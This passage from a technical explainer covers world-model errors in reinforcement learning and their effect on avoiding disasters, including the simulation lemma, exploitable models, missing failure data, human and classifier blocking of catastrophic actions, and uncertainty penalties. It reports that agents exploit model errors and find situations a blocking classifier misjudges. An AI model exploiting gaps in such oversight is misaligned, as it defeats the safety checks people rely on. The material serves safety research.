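That single gap ruined the forecasts. Eventually a stray black pixel appeared beside the ball in a predicted image. No real image contained such a pixel, so the model had not been trained to predict what should follow, and more stray pixels appeared around it. Within a few steps the picture was noise. The planner simulated 50 rollouts of up to 80 steps for each action but still played no better than chance.

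The simulation lemma puts a limit on how large the resulting error can be. Let δ be the model's largest one-step error, measured as the greatest amount by which the model and the world can differ in the probability they give to any set of next states, over all states and actions. Let *h* = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, which is the total weight that discounting gives to all future steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every policy π,

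|*J*_real(π) − *J*_model(π)| ≤ *h* − *h* / (1 + (*h* − 1)δ),

where *J* is the expected return in the real world or in the model. Kearns and Singh published the original lemma in 2002. This tighter version is due to Lobel and Parr (2024), and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses it to derive the results below.

When δ is very small, the right-hand side is roughly *h*²δ. With an error of 0.001 per step, the predicted return can be wrong by up to 0.09 at an effective horizon of 10 and up to 9 at an effective horizon of 100. The limit grows with the square of the horizon because a longer rollout has more steps where an error can occur, and each error can affect more later steps.

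The lemma uses the largest error anywhere. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives a related bound on how much a planner loses by relying on a flawed model, but it uses an average error over rollouts. Half the weight in that average goes to rollouts that start in states the planner's own policy visits. A developer who tests a model on held-out records instead measures its error in states that earlier policies visited. If the planner's policy reaches new states, the test may have missed important errors there.

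The same paper identifies a problem that better predictions of reward cannot solve. A flawed model can generate states that are impossible in the real world, and a reward function that is correct for every real state could assign them any value. Talvitie's example is a simple shooting game in which the size of the reward depends on where a bullet hits its target. The flawed model produces a garbled picture of an explosion, and no real data can show what reward that picture should get. In Talvitie's experiments, planning could fail catastrophically even with a perfect reward function.

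A disaster detector has the same problem. If engineers train one on real pictures of carts at the bottom of the platform, it may not report a fall when the world model predicts a blurred cart half on and half off the platform.

### When a model ranks policies in the wrong order

An error in the predicted return does no harm by itself. If a model overestimates every policy by 10 points, the planner still chooses the right one. What matters for the decision is whether the model puts policies in the right order, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its definition on this. A model is exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

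*J*_real(π) > *J*_real(π′) and *J*_model(π′) > *J*_model(π).

In other words, the real world favours one policy and the model favours the other.

The main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open subset. This means that for at least one policy in the set, every policy with slightly different action probabilities is also in the set. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless the policies rank exactly the same in the model as in the real world, or all have the same value in one of them. The result still holds if the set contains only policies within some fixed margin of the best one, so limiting a planner to good policies doesn't remove the problem.

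The proof considers small changes to a policy. If a change increases the return in the model but decreases it in the real world, or the reverse, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the open subset, the rankings by model return and real return agree there. The return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so this agreement extends to all other policies.

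The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title. It assumes that the two rankings differ, and shows that they must then put at least one pair of policies in opposite order, rather than differing only in ties. A model with wrong probabilities can still rank policies correctly. In one of the paper's examples, mixing 30 per cent uniform noise into every prediction doesn't change the order of the policies being compared. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the reversals are or whether a planner will find them. A model that prefers a policy worth 99.9 points to one worth 100 is exploitable by this definition, although choosing the worse policy loses only 0.1 points.

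The paper therefore adds a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if both differences are larger than ε, so that the model and the world disagree by a clear margin. The simulation lemma then gives a safe horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1, no pair of policies is reversed by more than the tolerance as long as the effective horizon is at most

*H*(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For example, suppose the tolerance is 1, the most the agent can earn in one step, and the largest one-step error is 0.01. The square root is then √400 = 20, and *H* = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. The formula also implies a simpler rule, that an effective horizon below √(ε/δ) is always safe. To double the horizon under this rule, developers have to cut the model's error to a quarter.

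The following example proves that the formula cannot be improved without further assumptions. An agent earns 1 point per step while it remains in a good state. The safe action keeps it there, while the dangerous action has probability δ, each time it is taken, of moving the agent to a state where it earns nothing and which it can never leave. The model swaps the two actions, so an agent that trusts it always chooses the dangerous one. If δ is 0.01 and the effective horizon is 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11 points and always taking the dangerous one is worth 10, so the agent loses 1 point. At an effective horizon of 100, the safe action is worth 100 points and the dangerous one about 50. The agent loses about half of its return, even though the model's probabilities are never wrong by more than 1 percentage point.

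### Far enough to see the disaster, short enough to trust the model

The formula is a limited guide to safety. Its proof covers only worlds with a finite number of states and actions, which leaves out most robots. The safe horizon also depends on the model's single worst error. If one action in one state leads somewhere completely different from what the model predicts, δ is 1, and with a tolerance of 1 the safe horizon falls to 2. Nobody can measure δ for a learned model, because that would require knowing the true outcome of every action in every state, including the fatal ones. But the bound describes the worst possible arrangement of errors, so planning beyond the safe horizon often does no harm.

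Severe disasters shrink the safe horizon further, because the formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose ordinary steps earn between 0 and 1 point but a disaster loses 1,000. The designer then has to rescale a range of 1,001 points to a range of 1, which reduces a tolerance of 1 point to about 0.001. With a one-step error of 0.01, the safe horizon drops from 11 to about 1.1, so the planner can safely consider little beyond the immediate reward.

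Rearranging the formula gives the accuracy a model needs for a given horizon. The table lists these values for a tolerance of 1 point.

| Effective horizon | Largest permitted one-step error, rewards from 0 to 1 | The same, with a disaster that costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 21 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 420,000 |
| 101 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 501 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 250 million |

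The cart from the previous section needs a horizon of 21 steps, and a model with a one-step error of 1 in 100 supports an effective horizon of only about half that. This comparison is right only to an order of magnitude, because discounting reduces the weight of future rewards gradually instead of cutting them off after a fixed number of steps. If the designer counts a fall as a loss of 1,000 points, the model has to be more than a thousand times as accurate as the same horizon requires with ordinary rewards.

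The planner's horizon has to be long enough to include the disaster and short enough for the model to remain reliable, and there may be no such horizon. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that agents with little data should plan over shorter horizons. That is good advice for earning reward, where ignoring the distant future makes an agent only slightly less efficient, but it can be bad advice for avoiding disasters, because the disaster may lie beyond the shorter horizon. Longer time steps would reduce the number of predictions needed, but each prediction would cover more time and be harder to get right.

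### Short rollouts from real states

The most common way around this conflict is to start many short rollouts from different states. The method in *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) stores every state the agent has visited in the real environment. It runs the model for only a few steps from states sampled from this store, then trains the policy on the resulting transitions. In a 1,000-step episode, some rollouts can start at step 900, so the policy gets practice in late situations without the model having to predict 900 steps ahead. The predictions come from an ensemble of models, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit the errors of any single one.

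Janner and colleagues conclude that this combination is "sufficient to prevent model exploitation". Their result is consistent with the theorem about exploitable models. Reversed pairs of policies still exist, but training on short rollouts didn't lead the policy to ones that noticeably reduced its performance on the benchmark tasks. That performance is averaged over ordinary runs, so it wouldn't reveal a fatal error that occurs once in 100,000 steps.

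*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that this method takes both the model's training data and the starting states for rollouts from the same store of real experience. The training data determine where the model is accurate. Short rollouts stay near states covered by those data, but longer ones drift away from them. The paper's own method estimates where the model is reliable and adjusts the length of each rollout accordingly.

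For disasters, however, the store of experience is the weak point. A five-step rollout covers half a second of the cart's movement, so it predicts a fall only if it starts close to the edge. The store contains such starting states only if the real cart has come within half a second of falling, or if somebody has added them by hand. If it does contain them, the agent can learn that those states are bad, then that the states leading to them are bad, and so on back to the point of no return, which can extend its foresight well beyond five steps.

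An agent that cuts a rollout short where the model becomes unreliable must still assume something about what would follow. If it assumes that unfamiliar states are about as good as familiar ones, it has no reason to avoid them. Penalizing uncertain predictions would give it a reason to do so.

### Keeping the search close to familiar behaviour

Another approach restricts the planner and leaves the model alone. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) say that an agent "overfits" to its model's errors when it always follows the model's best plan. They recommend regularising the planner, as a middle course between trusting the model completely and ignoring it. A regularised planner gives up some predicted reward to avoid plans that fit the model too closely. The paper reports that three versions of this idea reduced overfitting.

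In the example of the 1,000 plans, the planner could pick at random from the 100 accepted plans with the highest predicted reward instead of taking the top one. On average, one of those 100 is a fatal plan that the model missed, so the risk of choosing a fatal plan falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, even though the model is no better. However, the planner will usually pass over the best harmless plan.

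MuZero, the game-playing program that predicts only what its search uses, depends on a restriction of this kind. A network called the policy prior suggests promising actions, and the search mostly explores those. In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2024), He, Moerland and colleagues examined how well the model works without this guidance. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 agents on the Atari game Breakout.

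They first compared the model's predicted rewards with the true ones. The predictions were very accurate over one or two steps, but the errors grew steadily with the horizon, even for the behaviour that had produced the training data. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence of actions, the less accurately the model predicted its value. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also poorly predicted the value of the better policies that the same agents learned later, so an agent using such a model could consider a better policy without the model giving it a high score.

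He and colleagues then let the planner search with no preference for familiar actions. This failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. In the pole-balancing task it worked to some extent, but far less well than the same search with an exact model. With the policy prior switched back on, planning gave a limited improvement over the prior's own choices in the landing and pole-balancing tasks, and none in Breakout. Measurements in the pole-balancing task suggest that the prior helps by steering the search towards actions whose results the model predicts more accurately.

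The study covers three deterministic games and one type of model, and He and colleagues warn against applying the numbers to other designs. To isolate the model, they also replaced the learned value estimates at the end of each search path with random rollouts, so their planner was not exactly MuZero's.

Restricting a planner to familiar behaviour protects it from pursuing benefits that its model wrongly predicts for unfamiliar actions. But the restriction poses a serious difficulty for safety, because emergencies often call for unusual actions. A car that has only braked gently may need to swerve hard onto the verge, and its model will probably predict the result badly because the car has never tried it. A planner that strongly prefers familiar actions may not evaluate swerving at all.

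### Training a model on its own predictions

A model can also learn to correct its own errors. Normally, it learns to predict the real next image from a real past one. Talvitie's method in the miniature golf game, hallucinated replay, replaces some of the past images with the model's own flawed predictions but keeps the real next image as the correct answer. The model therefore learns to get from a flawed image back to an accurate one.

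In the golf game, the narrow model still produced stray black pixels, but it had learned to turn isolated black pixels white again. Its rollouts stayed intelligible, and planning went from no better than chance to nearly perfect. The model's one-step predictions were no more accurate than before, and in one version of the method they were much less accurate. Developers who chose between the models by one-step accuracy, the usual measure, would have picked one that was useless for planning.

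Two small changes to the game were each enough to spoil the ordinary model's predictions. In one, Talvitie added a display that showed the score at the end of each game. The model learned to predict the reward from the display, which worked perfectly on real images. In rollouts, the display turned to noise, which made the predicted rewards noisy too. In the other, he added a column of blinking lights unrelated to the ball. The model could not predict their pattern, and the errors spread from the lights into the rest of the image. Models trained with hallucinated replay planned well in both cases.

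Hallucinated replay works only in deterministic worlds, though it can handle random noise in the measurements. If a coin landed heads in the record and the model predicts tails, the model hasn't made a mistake, but hallucinated replay would train it to expect tails to be followed by whatever happened after heads. The 2014 version had no theoretical guarantees. Talvitie later developed a version with guarantees, but it also requires a deterministic world, and its rollouts have to choose actions without regard to the current state.

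Hallucinated replay also can't supply information that is missing from the training data. It makes predictions more stable, but they can still be wrong. For example, a model that has learned to remove isolated specks from its images might also remove real debris on the track if the training data contained nothing like it.

### Correcting the model with new experience

The usual remedy for all these errors is to let the agent act on its plans and record what happens. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber recommend running the new policy in the real environment, adding the results to the data, retraining the model and the policy, and repeating. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, called DAgger, also adds experience from the model's own plans to its training data. They proved that it leads to good planning if some model of the chosen type can predict accurately.

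Retraining the model on what happens when the agent acts in the real game works because the planner is good at finding the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that a certain movement puts out fireballs, the agent will try that movement in the real game and die, and the next model will be trained on that outcome. Each round of training removes the errors that the planner was most likely to exploit.

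An agent can use the same procedure safely when a mistake does little harm or can be reversed, as in a braking test far from the edge. But some errors concern only the disaster itself, such as a model that predicts solid floor beyond the end of the platform. The planner will steer the cart towards the drop because the model predicts more reward for travelling the extra metres. Unless somebody adds the drop to the model in advance, the agent will have no observation that corrects the error until the cart falls.

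## Why disasters are missing from the training data, and what the model learns instead

Records of real operation contain few disasters because disasters are rare, careful operators avoid the states that lead to them, and recordings often stop at the failure or are lost afterwards. More recording makes up for rarity, but not for careful operation or for cut-off or lost recordings.

Disasters are rarest in data from complicated surroundings. Ma and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars, where this problem is called the "curse of rarity". The more variables a traffic scene has, the smaller the share of the data that comes from safety-critical events. Collecting data for longer still helps, because if one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, a million trips should contain about ten.

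Collecting more data doesn't fill the gap if the operator is always careful. Suppose the operator of a cart on a loading platform always starts to brake 15 metres from the edge. Even a million runs would contain no example of the cart still at full speed 10 metres from the edge. Wang and colleagues point out that a dataset can include many observations of a scene but few outcomes for a particular action in it. The cart's cameras may have filmed the edge thousands of times but never recorded what happens if the cart accelerates towards it.

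Recordings stop at the failure because many simulators end the episode when a robot falls, and because a real crash can break the recording equipment. People also remove failures on purpose. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that robot datasets almost universally exclude failed attempts. This makes sense when the robot learns by imitation. In a block-pushing task in *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026), adding 8,000 failed attempts lowered an imitating robot's success rate from 15.1 to 13.6 per cent. A world model could have used the same recordings, because it has to predict the results of bad actions as well as good ones.

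### What average errors and clean records hide

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, which measures how far its predictions are from what happened. Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 recorded transitions are disasters, and the model's loss on those ten is 100 times its average. They raise the average loss by only about 0.1 per cent. Training would therefore favour a change that made ordinary predictions 0.2 per cent better and disaster predictions twice as bad, because the average loss would fall. Testing on held-out data is unlikely to reveal the problem, because a random test set of 10,000 transitions has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no disasters.

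As in Talvitie's golf game, average accuracy is a poor guide to a planner's performance even on tasks without disasters. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. They scored each model by its likelihood (the probability it gave to the transitions that occurred) and by the reward a planner earned with it. If better predictions reliably produced better control, the correlation between the two scores would be close to 1.

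| Data used to measure likelihood | Correlation, pole balancing | Correlation, running robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs by the learning agent | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole range of states | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Lambert and colleagues also deliberately altered the last layer of one pole-balancing model. The likelihood improved slightly, but the planner's reward fell from 176 to 98. The plans made with the two models looked much alike except at one moment, and that difference was enough to cause the drop in reward.

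Their proposed remedy gives transitions near the best trajectory more weight in training. It helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. It would also be the wrong correction for safety, because it gives less weight to transitions far from that trajectory, where most accidents happen.

A long record without disasters is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each trial has a probability *p* of disaster, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a fleet makes 100,000 trips without a disaster, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At 10,000 trips a day, that would mean a disaster about every three days. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the fleet would need 3 million trips without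 a disaster.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that future trials will resemble past ones. A clean record is therefore evidence only about the policy that produced it, so the careful operator's 100,000 runs can't be used to judge how safe a planner that brakes later would be.

### What a model predicts where it has no data

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied what world models predict for unfamiliar inputs. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks and games, and trained a world model on 200 of those environments. The model's rollouts often looked plausible but differed from what would really happen, mostly where data were scarce.

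Given an unfamiliar maze, the model could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. It could also predict much the same future whatever the agent did. In Pong, the predicted ball could jump back into play when a player scored. The cart's model might similarly draw more platform where the edge should be.

When a disaster is missing from the training data, the model tends to predict a harmless future instead, because nearly all the futures in the data are harmless. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also gives a more specific reason, stated as a short theorem. If the records contain only one action for each situation, a model that ignores the action can fit them exactly as well as one that takes it into account. For example, if the operator of a cart always brakes near an edge, the records fit both "braking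 slows the cart" and "carts slow down near the edge". A model that has learned the second rule will predict that the cart slows down even when the operator accelerates.

The theorem shows that the data allow this mistake, but a network won't necessarily make it. The cart has accelerated elsewhere on the platform, and the network may well apply what it learned there near the edge. If it doesn't, the records near the edge won't correct the mistake.

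Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's prediction behaves like a product of two factors, one for how likely a future looks from the scene alone and one for how well it fits the action. Suppose the scene alone favours success by 99 to 1, because almost every recorded attempt succeeded, and the action favours failure by 10 to 1. The combined odds are 99 to 10 in favour of success, so the model still predicts success, and the bad action only lowers its probability from 99 per cent to about 91 per cent.

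### How well current models predict failures

Researchers began to measure this directly in 2026, mostly with models of robot arms. Yang and colleagues altered successful actions so that they should fail, for example by loosening the robot's grip or releasing an object too early. The 12 model configurations they tested showed the failure in between 12.8 and 87.2 per cent of cases, and larger models were not reliably better. Automated judges scored the videos and agreed with human experts in just over 85 per cent of cases, so small differences between models are not reliable evidence that one is better.

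Xu and colleagues ran the altered actions in a simulator to confirm that they failed. They then gave 484 failing actions to a released model that rates how likely an action is to succeed. The model rated 79 per cent of them above the midpoint of its scale. When comparing a successful action with a failing one, it rated the successful action higher about half the time, which is no better than chance.

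A model's ability to foresee disasters depends most on whether it can locate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving or turning an object, that sharply alter a robot's success rate. They selected 60 such changes in a conventional simulator and repeated them in seven learned world models. The learned models understated the effect in 95.2 per cent of the comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced the robot's success rate from 100 per cent to zero in the conventional simulator. Four learned models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Repeated runs in the conventional simulator reproduced the changes almost exactly, so chance explains little of the discrepancy.

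In the same tests, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the differences between robot policies in each model matched those in the conventional simulator. The best model had a correlation of 0.60 for overall success rates but only 0.05 for the stage of the task at which policies failed. A developer could use that model to choose between two policies, but would learn almost nothing about where either one fails, which a safety engineer needs to know.

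Other developers report better results. The final training of the model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) used only successful demonstrations from one robot dataset, but the model still generated realistic failures in that setting, such as an arm that stops short of its target. *WMPO* (2025) reports that its model correctly predicted both successes and failures in the vast majority of validation cases. The model had learned that a square with a hole doesn't fit over a stick if the two are misaligned. In one case, though, it failed to predict that the square would jam on the stick at the last moment.

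These reports rest mainly on selected examples, so they don't contradict the benchmarks, but they suggest which failures a model can learn to predict from ordinary data. A robot arm that stops short of its target involves the same geometry as one that reaches it, while a jam depends on small details of contact that successful attempts seldom show.

### Giving rare events more weight

The easiest remedy is to make more use of the disasters already in the data. Developers can multiply the loss on them (reweighting) or show them to the model more often (oversampling). If each of the ten disasters in the earlier example appears 1,000 times, disasters make up about 1 per cent of the data instead of 0.001 per cent, so errors in predicting them add much more to the training loss.

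But the model will now predict disasters too often. Ma and colleagues note that developers who oversample rare events have to recalibrate the probabilities. In this example, they would divide the predicted odds by 1,000, so a forecast of 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1, would become about 0.1 per cent. Developers can avoid the distortion by choosing which examples to oversample by situation instead of outcome. If they oversample every approach to the edge, whether or not the cart fell, the proportion of falls among those approaches stays correct.

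Hansen and Wang took a similar approach across tasks, sampling each one equally often because the 20 largest supplied 26 per cent of the video frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7 per cent. Equal sampling reduced all three of their indicators of false predictions and made the rollouts more accurate. It also worked better than changing the weights in the loss.

No form of reweighting adds information. A model shown the same ten accidents 1,000 times each may memorise them, and if the data contain no accidents, there are none to repeat. When Xu and colleagues oversampled the failures already in their robot's training data, the share of failing actions that the model rated as likely successes fell only from 79.5 to 78.3 per cent.

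### Near misses and a person who blocks the action

Near misses are more common than disasters and contain much of the same information. Ma and colleagues recommend recording each one, including the action taken, what followed and whether the recovery worked. Engineers could also stage near misses by painting a line across the middle of the loading platform and treating it as the edge. The cart can then cross the line at full speed as often as necessary, which provides real braking distances without any damage. This works only if the floor is the same in both places, and the model still has to learn from other data that carts fall off real edges.

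People can also label dangerous actions without letting them happen. Saunders and colleagues slowed down three Atari games and had a person watch every frame for the first four and a half hours of an agent's training. The person blocked each action that would have caused a catastrophe, such as shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders. Every blocked action became a labelled example for a classifier that later took over the blocking.

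Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the classifier oversaw them, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. The Pong classifier even stopped an agent that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, where the player can die in many different ways, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. The agent still found situations that the classifier misjudged, much as planners find the errors in a world model.

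The main drawback of having a person block an agent's dangerous actions is the time it takes, which grows as those actions become rarer. If an agent attempts one in every 10,000 frames and the classifier needs 1,000 examples, someone has to watch 10 million frames, which takes about 280 hours at ten frames a second. Saunders and colleagues estimate that their method would need years of human time for other Atari games. Because a blocked action has no recorded outcome, a world model also can't learn from these labels what would have happened next, although a classifier can learn which actions to block.

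A classifier or an agent must then generalise from the hazards it has seen to ones it hasn't. Kenton, Filos and colleagues studied this in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) by training agents on a limited number of game levels and testing them on new ones. Agents that performed perfectly on the training levels could fail dangerously on the new levels. In a simple grid world, averaging several networks and adding a blocking classifier reduced catastrophes considerably. In CoinRun, a more varied platform game, similar methods made no significant difference. However, disagreement between the networks helped predict whether a catastrophe would occur within the next few steps, so an agent could use it to decide when to ask a person for help.

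### Failures made on purpose

Researchers can also collect the missing failures by causing them deliberately where they do little harm. Xu and colleagues start from a successful recording and change the robot's actions from a chosen moment on, for instance by tilting its wrist by increasing amounts. They run each altered version in a simulator or on a real robot, record the result, and train the model on both the failures and the altered attempts that still succeed. Because the data now include different actions from the same situation, a model that ignores the action no longer fits them.

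In the main simulated test, the share of failing actions rated as likely successes fell from 80 per cent to between 30 and 43 per cent, depending on the training run. In the best run, the model rated a successful action above a failing one 74 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent. On a real robot arm that moved cups, the model predicted outcomes that looked like successes for 10 of 30 failures, down from 27.

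The kind of failure mattered more than the number. Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 failures made by altering successful recordings with training on 140 failures produced by the robot's own policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on the altered recordings rated successful actions 0.124 higher than failing ones on average, compared with 0.014 for the model trained on the policy's failures. The comparison somewhat favours the altered recordings, because the test failures were made with the same kinds of alteration.

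Checking the outcomes also mattered. When the team labelled every altered attempt as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded, the average rating of successful actions fell from 0.58 to 0.15. Such a model rarely misses a failure but raises far too many false alarms. On one set of longer tasks, the model rated only 2.5 per cent of failing actions as likely successes, but it also rated over 99 per cent of successful actions as likely failures. Training on altered recordings did not correct this.

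Even the successful version has drawbacks. False alarms rose from 31 to 38 per cent in the main test. The model also chooses the robot's actions, and in one experiment, brief training on grasping failures reduced its success at opening drawers from 28 in 30 attempts to 17 in 30. Longer training reversed most of this decline. Using the improved ratings to pick the best of several candidate actions brought no clear benefit. In the block-pushing task, where a policy learned entirely inside a world model, adding the 8,000 failed attempts to the model's data raised the average success rate from 17.3 to 18.5 per cent, which is within the variation between runs.

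*WorldGuide* (2026) recommends drawing failures from two sources. Random noise, moved objects and scripted mistakes in a simulator produce a wide range of crude failures. Half-trained versions of the robot's policy produce subtler failures that come close to success, such as letting go slightly too early.

Hansen and Wang use the model to choose which data to collect next. The agent simulates several action sequences with the model and carries out the one where the model seems least reliable. With this method, 50 real trajectories were enough to adapt the model to an unfamiliar environment. The method efficiently finds gaps in the data when used in a simulator, but on the loading platform it could send the cart towards the edge, where the model is unreliable because no cart has been there.

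All these methods need a setting where failure does little harm. A robot can drop a cup 90 times, but nobody can collect 90 real examples of a cart going over the edge with someone below. Those failures have to come from a simulator, so the model also learns the simulator's errors.

### Learning about disasters from video and text

The many internet videos of falls, crashes and spills may substitute for the disasters missing from a model's own records. A model trained on them might predict that a cart will fall even if no cart in its own records ever did. *MiraBench* offers some support for this, but its results are difficult to interpret.

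The general video generators in that test, which take text instructions, mostly showed failures more often than models that receive a robot's motor commands. But the text described the failure, for example that the robot lets go too early, so the generators only had to illustrate it. A model that receives motor commands has to predict the failure from them.

DreamDojo, a model that learned from large numbers of videos of people, allows a fairer comparison. Its smaller version showed the failure in 48.7 per cent of cases. After further training on one robot's successful demonstrations, this fell to 23.1 per cent, while the share of tasks it completed under normal actions rose from 14 to 92 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude that training only on successes improves the wrong ability. Part of the drop may have occurred because the model seldom showed success under any action before the extra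 training, and so seldom showed it under a bad one. But this can't be the full explanation, because the larger version completed only 18 per cent of tasks before the extra training and still showed the failure in just 12.8 per cent of cases.

Text covers an even wider range of disasters, including many that nobody has filmed. A model can learn from text that carts fall off platforms, but text rarely says how far from the edge a particular cart has to brake, which a planner also needs to know.

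### What an agent can achieve without seeing the disaster

An agent can sometimes avoid a disaster without predicting it. Plaut and colleagues propose giving the agent a mentor, and they studied how often it would have to ask for help. In each of a series of situations, the agent either acts on its own or asks the mentor what to do. It learns only from what the mentor does, so it needs no examples of disasters.

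The first result is that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, its earlier answers don't help in new situations, so any agent must either keep asking it at a steady rate forever or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

The outlook is better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an agent could learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm with two guarantees. Over time, the share of situations in which the agent asks for help approaches zero, and so does the difference between its chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's. The proof also assumes that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one, so the agent can transfer knowledge between them.

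For example, suppose the cart always approaches the edge at the same speed, and the operator brakes whenever the edge is closer than a certain distance, which the agent doesn't know. If the operator has braked at 12 metres and held speed at 18, the agent can brake below 12 and hold speed above 18 without asking. It asks only when the distance is between the two, and each answer narrows the gap. If the distances come up at random, the agent will ask at most about 14 times on average in the first 1,000 situations and about 28 times in the first million. It always makes the same choice as the operator, and the cart never falls.

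The guarantee is only as good as the mentor, since an agent that imitates a reckless operator will be about as likely to crash. The mentor must also be available whenever the agent asks, and there must be time to wait for the answer, which rules out many emergencies. The assumption about similar situations is the hardest to satisfy outside simple examples. If the floor is wet and the agent measures only distance, it will treat 18 metres as just as safe as on a dry day. An agent that works from camera images can't tell how similar two situations are by subtracting one number from another. If it mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, it will act without asking the mentor.

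## Penalising plans that rest on uncertain predictions

A planner can't measure its model's errors directly, but it can rely less on predictions that show signs of being likely to be wrong. The usual sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task. The models make similar predictions where training data were plentiful, but their predictions can differ where data were scarce, so the size of the disagreement can serve as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

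### From disagreement to a number

Much later work builds on PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. It works as follows:

1. For each of five neural networks, PETS draws a separate training set from the agent's records. It picks records at random, and can pick the same one more than once, until the set is as large as the original.
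2. Each network learns to predict an average next state and a variance around it. The variance represents randomness in the world.
3. To evaluate an action sequence, PETS simulates 20 copies of the agent, called particles. In one version, each particle follows the same network for the whole rollout.
4. The planner averages the reward over all particles, searches for the best sequence with the cross-entropy method, and carries out the first action.

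Comparing the particles separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Particles that follow the same network differ only because of randomness in the world. Differences in the average outcome between networks come from a lack of data.

The random draws matter most for rare events. Each record has about a 37 per cent chance of being left out of a network's training set. If the records contain a single fall, about three of the five networks will have been trained on it, and their predictions near that state will probably differ from those of the other two.

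PETS was designed to learn from less data, and it does not penalise disagreement among its networks. Suppose a safe route has a known return of 8. For a shortcut, four networks predict a return of 11.5 and the fifth predicts 4. The average is 10, so PETS takes the shortcut. The standard deviation of the five predictions is 3. A planner that subtracts this from the average would value the shortcut at 7 and take the safe route.

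### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

In 2020, two research groups independently developed penalties of this kind for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records. Because the agent can't try anything out, it can't discover that its model is wrong.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward for each simulated step with

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*),

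where *u* is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets its weight. They prove that no policy's return in the penalised model exceeds its true return, provided that *u* is never smaller than the model's actual one-step error, for any state or action, and that λ is large enough. The policy that does best in the penalised model should then be roughly as good as the one that produced the records, or better, because the model is usually accurate about familiar behaviour.

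The required weight λ is large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and no further assumptions about the task, it has to be γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99. If the model's probabilities are off by one percentage point, the penalty is 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step.

The version that Yu and colleagues tested lacks this guarantee, as they acknowledge. Nobody can compute the model's true error, so they base the penalty on the largest amount of randomness that any network in the ensemble predicts. The original penalty doesn't compare the networks' average predictions, although some later accounts, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describe it as ensemble disagreement. Relying only on predicted randomness is a weakness, because Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data.

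MOPO's penalty often helped. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees after learning from records of running straight ahead. It scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it. But the penalty lowered the score when the method learned from records of a hopping robot that included expert runs. MOPO scored 24 on a scale where 100 is expert level, less than half the score of the same method without a penalty. Simple imitation of the records scored 112.

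Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, later raised the score on these records to 106 with the same kind of penalty. Their automated search chose a weight of 39 and rollouts of 43 steps, whereas the original had tried only the values 1 and 5 for each setting. Good settings can therefore make the method work, but the obvious way to find them is to test policies in the real environment. Lu and colleagues hope that future methods will let researchers judge policies without such tests.

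### Ending the rollout where knowledge runs out

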